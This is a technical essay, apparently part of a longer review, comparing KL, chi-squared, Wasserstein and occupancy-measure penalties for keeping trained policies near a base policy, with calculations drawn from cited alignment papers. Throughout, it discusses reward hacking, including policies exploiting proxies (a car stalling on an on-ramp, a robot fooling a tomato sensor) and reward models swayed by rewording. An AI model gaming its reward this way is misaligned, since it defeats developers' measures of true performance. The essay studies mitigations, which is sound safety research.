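The best case for a graded distance is *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the usual KL penalty for leaving the base policy with one based on Wasserstein distance. In its opening example, a model names the object in a picture of a small cat. The base policy outputs "cat", one new policy outputs "kitten" and another outputs "table". If the policies put no probability on each other's words, KL is infinite for both new policies. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their equal mixture, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for both. Ranking "kitten" as the smaller change requires a distance between words.

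Computing an exact Wasserstein distance at every token would be slow, so Na and colleagues smooth it. They choose the transport plan that minimizes

average distance − τ · (entropy of the plan),

with τ = 0.01. The entropy term favours plans that spread probability over many routes, and the best plan then has the form

P(i, j) = u(i) · exp(−d(i, j)/τ) · v(j),

where i is a token under the new policy and j a token under the base policy. The algorithm rescales u and v in turn until the plan's totals match both policies. The penalty for token i is τ·ln u(i), which is large if the new policy gives i more probability than the base policy gives to i and its close neighbours. (Na and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, but their derivation gives a plus. The slip is probably only in print, since the penalty rose and fell with KL in training, with a correlation of 0.92.) Their table keeps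 only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treats all others as infinitely far away. The method added 2.5% to training time.

The main experiments trained Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts and hold helpful dialogues. GPT-4 compared its answers, in five batches of 50, with those of a model trained with the usual KL penalty.

| Penalty | Wins against KL, summaries | Wins against KL, dialogue |
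|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 61% | 62% |
| Chi-squared | 54% | 34% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20% | 42% |
| KL in reverse order | 4% | 56% |
| Total variation | 5% | 38% |

The advantage over KL was smaller with other models, at 53% for a seven-billion-parameter Gemma on summaries and 56% for a small Qwen model on dialogue. On programming problems, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 8.3% to 8.8%.

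The low figures for the other penalties are weak evidence against those distances. By Na and colleagues' formula, the TV penalty on a token is |u − 1|/(2u), where u is now the token's density ratio. A token whose probability has halved gets a penalty of 0.5, and one whose probability has doubled gets 0.25. If training treats this penalty as an ordinary reward, it pushes the first token further down, away from the base policy. The chi-squared penalty also punishes tokens that have lost probability. The KL penalty does not have this defect, so the fair comparison is with KL, and it shows a modest gain in answer quality.

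In every run, Na and colleagues used a fixed reward model or a fixed test of the code, rather than refitting a reward model on the new outputs. They did not measure whether their policies found fewer exploits. Their penalty was weaker than KL on average, which may account for part of the gain.

For a refitting loop, the leniency could be a serious problem. The following calculation is not from their paper. Let w be the strength of the penalty, and consider a single choice between outputs with scores r(y). The best policy replaces each output x of the base policy by y with probability proportional to

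exp((r(y) − w·d(x, y)) / (wτ)).

The base probability of y does not appear in this formula. With the settings for summaries, w is 0.05, and the KL baseline has strength 0.005. Suppose an exploit has base probability 10⁻¹² and competes with an answer that the base policy almost always gives. Under the KL penalty, the exploit must score 0.005·ln(10¹²) ≈ 0.14 higher than that answer to become equally likely. Under the Wasserstein penalty, it must score 0.05 higher if its distance from that answer is 1, and 0.005 higher if the distance is 0.1.

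The policy also reacts more abruptly to a refit. The earlier bound on TV, R/(4λ) for score changes within a range R, still holds with wτ in place of λ, but it is ten times weaker than for the KL baseline on summaries and 200 times weaker on dialogue. A Wasserstein penalty therefore does not make the policy in a refitting loop more stable, even though W1 appears in the convergence theorem.

The table also has only one entry for each pair of tokens, regardless of the sentence, so "kitten" is as close to "cat" in the instructions for a veterinary drug as in a picture caption.

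### How steep reward models are

Tests of how far scores move after small edits give indirect evidence about β. If the score is a weighted sum of features, a jump in the score means the features have jumped, and the gradient depends on the features. But the features can also jump without moving the score, because their changes can cancel out in the sum.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited mathematics problems and their worked solutions, then rescored the solutions with two open models that grade each step from 0 to 1.

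| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Changing numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |

If a rewording changes ten words and the last edit changes two numbers, the last edit moves the score more than a hundred times as much per changed word. A good grader should behave this way, since the old solution no longer answers the question. A good reward model's score must therefore be able to change sharply over a small edit distance. With a small β, changing the numbers would barely affect the score.

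Many reward models give similar outputs scores that are too close together when one is correct and the other is not. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests them on pairs of answers, one correct and one with factual errors added. In *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best of the models compared chose correctly in 73% of the chat comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark also varies the style of the answers, which probably explains some of the mistakes.

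Others are too steep where the meaning stays the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of edit to the inputs of ten leading reward models. Swapping the formats of correct and incorrect mathematics answers lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some edits hardly affected the ranking of answers but changed the scores a lot. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that replacing the most influential words with synonyms found by search can reverse a model's preference. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that some general vision-language models switched between "success" and "failure" on more than half of the recorded behaviours when the instruction described the goal instead of the action. Models trained specifically as reward models were much steadier.

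A few of these reversals may be correct, because paraphrasing sometimes changes the meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) checked 400 automatic paraphrases and found 9 potentially invalid ones, which is too few to explain the larger effects.

Wu and colleagues reduced the steepness directly by penalizing the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. Paraphrasing then lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 1.4 percentage points instead of 5.0. The loss hardly changed on harder chat questions, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and it grew on reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5.

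*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) defends the assumption of a finite β in retraining loops because real data are finite and standard networks have a finite slope on a bounded domain. Both points are true, but a finite β may still be far too large for convergence, which requires εβ/γ to be below 1. The W1 theorem also depends on the steepest slope, which can be far above the average. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) measured how strongly the value of a language model's continuations depends on its next-token probabilities. The fitted slope was about 0.04, but 5% of the local slopes were above about 1.5, nearly forty times as steep. Training may well lead a policy to the outputs where the slope is steepest.

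### Outputs the distance was not trained on

Optimization can lead a policy to outputs where the reward model is steeper than on ordinary text. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a smaller Skywork grader and then reworded its solutions to new problems. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, about eight times the fall from rewording in the table above. That factor is rough because the problems and the size of the grader also differed. But rewording removed 43% of the policy's gain in score, which suggests that the policy had learned phrasings to which the grader was unusually sensitive. A β estimated from old outputs would have been much too low.

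Learned distances have the same weakness. Frias fitted a check that combined cosine with word overlap, then tested it on two other sets of texts. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful rewrites, its accuracy was 75% on the first set but 53%, close to chance, on the second, which came from a separate writing session. A newly trained policy is also a new source of text, so a check that works on the old outputs may fail on the new ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) makes a related point, citing earlier work in which reward models trained on the same data behaved very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

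A model can be built so that a guarantee holds even for text it has not seen. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained text classifiers whose scores provably change by at most 1 per edited character, for any text. This method makes the classifiers less accurate. On a set of news articles, they could guarantee a correct answer after any single edit for 39% of the texts, and after any two edits for 14%. The method also constrains only the model, while the gradient depends on the judges' verdicts as well. People can still judge "withhold" and "administer" differently, whatever the model's architecture.

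Another safeguard is to add a constant c to the embedding distance between any two different texts. W1 is then at least c·TV, so it can't be small when much probability has moved. If no gradient is longer than M, β is at most 2M/c, however poor the embedding is. But the resulting bound (2M/c)·W1 is never smaller than 2M·TV, so without further knowledge about the new region, the embedding gives no tighter bound than TV does.

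That knowledge has to come from judgements of new outputs. A developer can pair each new output with an old one, as a transport plan does, and ask judges about both. Suppose that in all but a share s of the pairs, the gradients differ by at most β times the distance. The average gradient then changes by at most

β · (average distance) + 2M·s.

With β = M = 1, an average distance of 0.1 and s = 0.01, this bound is 0.12. If the policy has reworded all its answers, TV is 1 and its bound is 2, so the learned distance gives a much tighter bound here. If 300 random pairs include no exception, s is probably below 1%. However, the learned-distance bound covers only one change of model. Convergence would need a similar bound for every change the loop might make, with s shrinking in proportion to the change.

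## Whether to compare single actions or whole courses of behaviour

The distances so far have compared complete outputs. For a policy that acts in many steps, such as a controller that doses insulin all day, we can compare either action distributions or occupancy measures. The action distribution gives the probability of each action in a given state, while the occupancy measure gives the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. Small differences in the action distributions can lead to a large difference in the occupancy measure.

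### A small leak

Suppose an agent starts in a normal state, and a mistake at any step takes it to a trap it never leaves. The base policy makes the mistake with probability 0.0001 per step, and a new policy with probability 0.01. After 100 steps, the new policy is in the trap with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, and the base policy with probability of about 0.01.

The occupancy measure usually gives later steps less weight, through a discount factor δ just below 1:

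μ(s, a) = (1 − δ) · Σ δᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t).

With δ = 0.99, the trap takes up 50% of the new policy's occupancy and 1% of the base policy's.

| Distance from base policy | One choice in the normal state | State occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.49 |
| KL | 0.036 | 1.6 |
| Chi-squared | 0.98 | 24.5 |

A penalty on action distributions typically averages the divergence over the states that the new policy visits. The agent has no choice of action in the trap, so the divergence there is zero, and the average KL is only 0.018. This average shrinks as the policy spends more time in the trap.

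Adding up the divergences avoids this problem. The KL divergence between two whole courses of behaviour equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between the individual choices. Over 100 steps, the new policy makes about 63 choices in the normal state, each with a divergence of 0.036, for a total of 2.30. The KL divergence between the two policies' states after step 100 can never exceed this total, and here it is 2.27.

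Action distances can also be too large. A controller that alternates between giving slightly too much and slightly too little insulin may differ from the base policy at every step as much as one that always gives too little. But the patient's glucose stays about right under the first controller and drifts under the second.

### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses occupancy measures to define when a proxy is reasonable and when a policy exploits it. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

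Let ΔP and ΔT be the new policy's gains over the base policy in proxy reward and true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

ΔT ≥ (1/r) · (ΔP − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures, with the base policy's as the reference. To prove it, they scale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 − r², and the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the convergence proof limits how far its average can move. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. If it rises by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375.

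Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

ΔT ≥ r·ΔP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔP²).

This raises the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.375 to 0.46. But both bounds are positive exactly when ΔP exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²), so they guarantee improvement for the same policies.

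Both theorems require the base policy to visit every state-action pair that the new policy visits, because the correlation contains no information about other pairs. Pairs that are rare under the base policy are almost as bad. For the exploit that goes from one output in a trillion to one in a hundred, χ² is 10⁸, and with r = 0.9 the proxy would have to rise by more than 4,300 standard deviations. This caution is justified if the true reward has no known lower limit, since an output that rare could be extremely harmful and still hardly affect the variance under the base policy.

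The guarantee can also be uninformative when the new policy doesn't visit anything new. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards without visiting anything new, but their bound is not positive for any such policy.

### Why averaged action penalties fail

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can give such a guarantee. Their Theorem A.5 covers any penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence averaged over the visited states. The f-divergences include KL, total variation and chi-squared. For each such penalty, they construct an environment where a policy scores better than the base policy after the penalty but earns less true reward.

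The environment has four states. In two of them the proxy equals the true reward, and the agent can't leave. In the third, the true reward is 1 but the proxy is −1, and an exit leads permanently to the fourth, where the signs are reversed. The base policy takes the exit with probability 1 − δ per step, and the new policy with twice that probability. For r = 0.5 the results are:

| δ | Exit probability, base and new | Change in true reward | Average action KL | Chi-squared, state occupancy |
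|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% and 2% | −0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.028 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% and 0.2% | −0.083 | 0.000032 | 0.028 |

The proxy rises by 0.083 in both rows. A long enough horizon makes the action penalty arbitrarily small without changing the harm.

This argument depends on a penalty that stays fixed as the horizon grows. If we add up the KL divergences with the same discounting instead of averaging them, the total is about 0.03 in both rows, and a large enough weight on it would rule out this policy. So the theorem is a stronger objection to averaging than to action KL itself. But even the sum would not give the guarantee of Theorem 5.1, because a small KL still allows large changes in heavy-tailed rewards.

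### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, with five random seeds for each setting. In the glucose simulator, a policy doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on the on-ramp forever, which let the cars on the highway go faster. In the pandemic environment, the proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns. In a small gridworld, a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The fifth environment is language model training.

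An occupancy measure has no simple formula in these simulators, so their algorithm trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. It then derives the density ratio from the discriminator's output. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength, with occupancy taken over states and actions together.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
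|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 7.32 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| True reward as target | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

(For occupancy KL on tomatoes, their main table prints 6.86, but their full results include 7.32 at a better strength.)

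The glucose results are the best evidence for comparing occupancy. None of the 21 action penalty strengths tested, 14 for KL and 7 for chi-squared, brought the median above the base policy. Changing from action KL to occupancy KL gained 24,500 points, and changing from occupancy KL to occupancy chi-squared gained only another 1,300. Switching from actions to occupancy therefore mattered much more than the choice of divergence for glucose, although the divergence also mattered on tomatoes.

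The other two simulators give weaker support. In traffic, all four penalties in the table did well, but a chi-squared penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, barely better than the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, the occupancy chi-squared penalty closed about a ninth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward.

Every figure is also somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer would not know.

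### The language model

For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty scored 16.81 ± 0.27, and training with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 ± 0.07, where ± gives the standard deviation across seeds. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation for the KL penalty.

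Chi-squared looks more reliable. It beat the base policy at five of the nine strengths tested, whereas KL did so at two. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. The KL models won up to 54% of the time, but only 12% in one run.

The way Laidlaw and colleagues implemented the penalties may explain part of this. They added to the training loss, for each sampled answer with density ratio ρ,

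KL: λ · (ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1),

chi-squared: λ · (ρ + 1/ρ − 2).

The averages of these terms are correct estimates of the two divergences, but the averages of their gradients are not the gradients of those divergences. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, assumes that training differentiates the terms while holding the sampled answers fixed, as is usual. On average, the first term then gives the gradient of KL in reverse order, KL(base‖new), and the second gives the gradient of the same reversed KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. As shown earlier, reversed KL barely changes when a new exploit appears. The experiment may therefore have compared a penalty that is largely insensitive to new outputs with one that is sensitive to them, in which case it would be little evidence about KL in its usual order.

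### How strongly each penalty resists a rare output

The intended penalties also differ greatly. Each bracketed expression above is how much an output with density ratio ρ contributes to that divergence per visit by the new policy.

| Density ratio ρ | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 98 |
| 10¹⁰ | 22 | 10¹⁰ |

KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. So for scores between 0 and R, a KL penalty of strength λ lets an output become up to about e^(R/λ) times as likely, but a penalty of λ/2 times chi-squared lets it become only up to 1 + R/λ times as likely. With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, these limits are about 500 million and 21.

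In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) base their case for chi-squared on how well the data cover the new policy. They assume a developer has comparisons between the base policy's answers and cannot collect more. They measure coverage by the ratio of the new policy's density to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's answers. This average is 1 + χ², the same quantity that determined how far old judgements reach. If the fitted reward has a root mean square error of e on the base policy's answers, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most about e·√(1 + χ²).

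A chi-squared penalty offsets this growth. The difference e·√χ² − λ·χ² never exceeds e²/(4λ), however far the policy moves, so with e = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 it is at most 0.05. A KL penalty can't guarantee this in general, because chi-squared can be enormous when KL is small. Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared penalty to prove that their method falls short of any comparison policy by an amount that shrinks roughly like √(C/n), where C is the coverage of that comparison policy alone. The guarantee for the usual KL-based method depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

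Their example has four answers. A safe answer is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the base policy's output. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, have probability 1/(2n) each. The last answer is worth 0 and makes up the rest. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one. The table shows the best policies under that wrong reward, with a plain chi-squared penalty of λ/2 times the divergence.

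| λ | Share of wrong answer, KL | True value, KL | Share of wrong answer, chi-squared | True value, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.002 | 5.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3.5% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2.2% | 0.49 |

Always giving the safe answer would be worth 0.5, but no strength of KL penalty does noticeably better than 0.42. A penalty strong enough to suppress the wrong answer also leaves the worthless one too likely.

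Huang and colleagues propose adding a KL term to chi-squared, which makes their method a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested both methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a model of about a billion parameters, three seeds and GPT-4o as the judge.

| λ | Passes through the data | Wins, chi-squared and KL | Wins, DPO |
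|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the best setting, the two methods perform equally well. The new method's performance degrades far less when the penalty is weak or training runs long, much as chi-squared's did in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model runs. Part of this difference arises because the same λ gives a stronger penalty under the new method, whose policies also stayed closer to the base policy in KL.

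### What counts as a state for a language agent

Laidlaw and colleagues show that when a language model gives a single reply to a prompt, every f-divergence is the same for actions as for occupancy, because the reply is the action and the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. If each token counts as an action instead, they prove that the discounted sum of action KLs equals the occupancy KL, because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text.

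The second result does not carry over to chi-squared. If tokens are chosen independently and each choice has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, then 1 + χ² multiplies across tokens, so the divergence over 100 tokens is 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.7, while the separate values add up to only 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including the tools' responses, each transcript can still arise in only one way. The probabilities of the tools' responses are the same under both policies and cancel in the density ratio, so the occupancy KL again equals the discounted sum of action KLs.

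The two comparisons differ once the developer uses a shorter description of the state, such as which files exist and which permissions the agent holds. An agent then incurs no penalty for rewording its messages, but it does for deleting a file. As with total variation on summaries, though, the penalty misses any harmful change that the description leaves out. Choosing the description takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a ground distance for W1.

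Huang and colleagues leave general many-step problems to future work. Laidlaw, Liu and their colleagues also used single replies in their language-model tests, and their evidence on long courses of behaviour comes from the simulators.

### Retests and criticism

Liu and colleagues retrained Laidlaw and colleagues' method in the same five environments and found that some of its policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits. In theory the penalty for such visits should be enormous, but the discriminator had received too few updates in each round to estimate the density ratio well. With more updates, these visits became much rarer and worst-case performance improved. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but they say the discriminator may have missed them.

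They also prove that the error of the estimated ratio shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it can take 16 times as many samples. This error is averaged under the base policy, so mistakes on outputs the base policy almost never produces barely affect it. If a discriminator entirely missed the exploit whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 1%, it would estimate a ratio of 0 instead of 10¹⁰, but this would add only 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 to the average error. The estimate of chi-squared would be wrong by 10⁸.

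Laidlaw and colleagues also capped the penalty for any single visit because training crashed without a cap. The penalty they tested therefore lacks the property that sets chi-squared apart, which is that it keeps growing as ratios become extreme. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little, so their success probably came from moderate ratios.

A more basic objection is that the best policy may also be far from the base policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe one, one that exploits the proxy, and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether an occupancy penalty measured from the safe policy could, at any strength λ, rank the policy trained on the true reward first. Suppose the safe, best and exploiting policies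 earn proxy rewards of 10, 20 and 50, and the best and exploiting policies are at distances 2 and 4 from the safe one. The best policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 5, and beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 15, so no value of λ ranks the best policy first.

The table gives the share of ten seeds in which at least one strength worked. The policies either chose actions with probabilities that rose with their estimated value ("graded"), or took the one with the highest estimate, with 5% random exploration ("greedy").

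| Penalty and policies | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √χ², graded | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| KL, graded | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| √χ², greedy | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| KL, greedy | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Chi-squared does slightly better than KL here, but neither is dependable. The tomato result seems to contradict Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy penalty worked very well in a similar world. But their base policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act randomly 10% of the time, so a much better policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues' safe policy had only limited training, in a world without the exploit. The test also compares only three policies, so a penalty that fails it may still produce some improvement over the safe policy.

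### From a fixed base policy to a refitting loop

All these experiments hold a policy near a fixed base policy while it optimizes a fixed proxy or learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They show which distance tracks harm, but not which one makes a refitting loop converge. Two policies that are each within a total variation of 0.1 of the base policy are at most 0.2 apart. This limit stays at 0.2 however similar their reward models are, but convergence requires the distance between the policies to shrink in proportion to the difference between the reward models.

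What the distance compares matters for convergence as well. Suppose judges rate single steps sampled from an agent's runs, so that the data follow its occupancy measure. In the example with the trap, a mistake probability of p gives the trap a share of

δp/(1 − δ + δp).

With δ = 0.99, raising p from 0 to 0.001 raises this share from 0 to 0.09. For very small p, the share grows 99 times as fast as p. A developer who calculates the sensitivity ε from single choices could therefore get a value 99 times too small, and the convergence condition might appear to hold when it doesn't.

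A developer could also apply Theorem 5.1 afresh in each round, with the latest policy as the base. If the bound were positive in every round, the true reward would rise in every round, even if the loop never settled. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a fitted reward has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the true reward if its mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance. But the approach requires judgements that reflect the true reward, so it fails if the judges miss an exploit.
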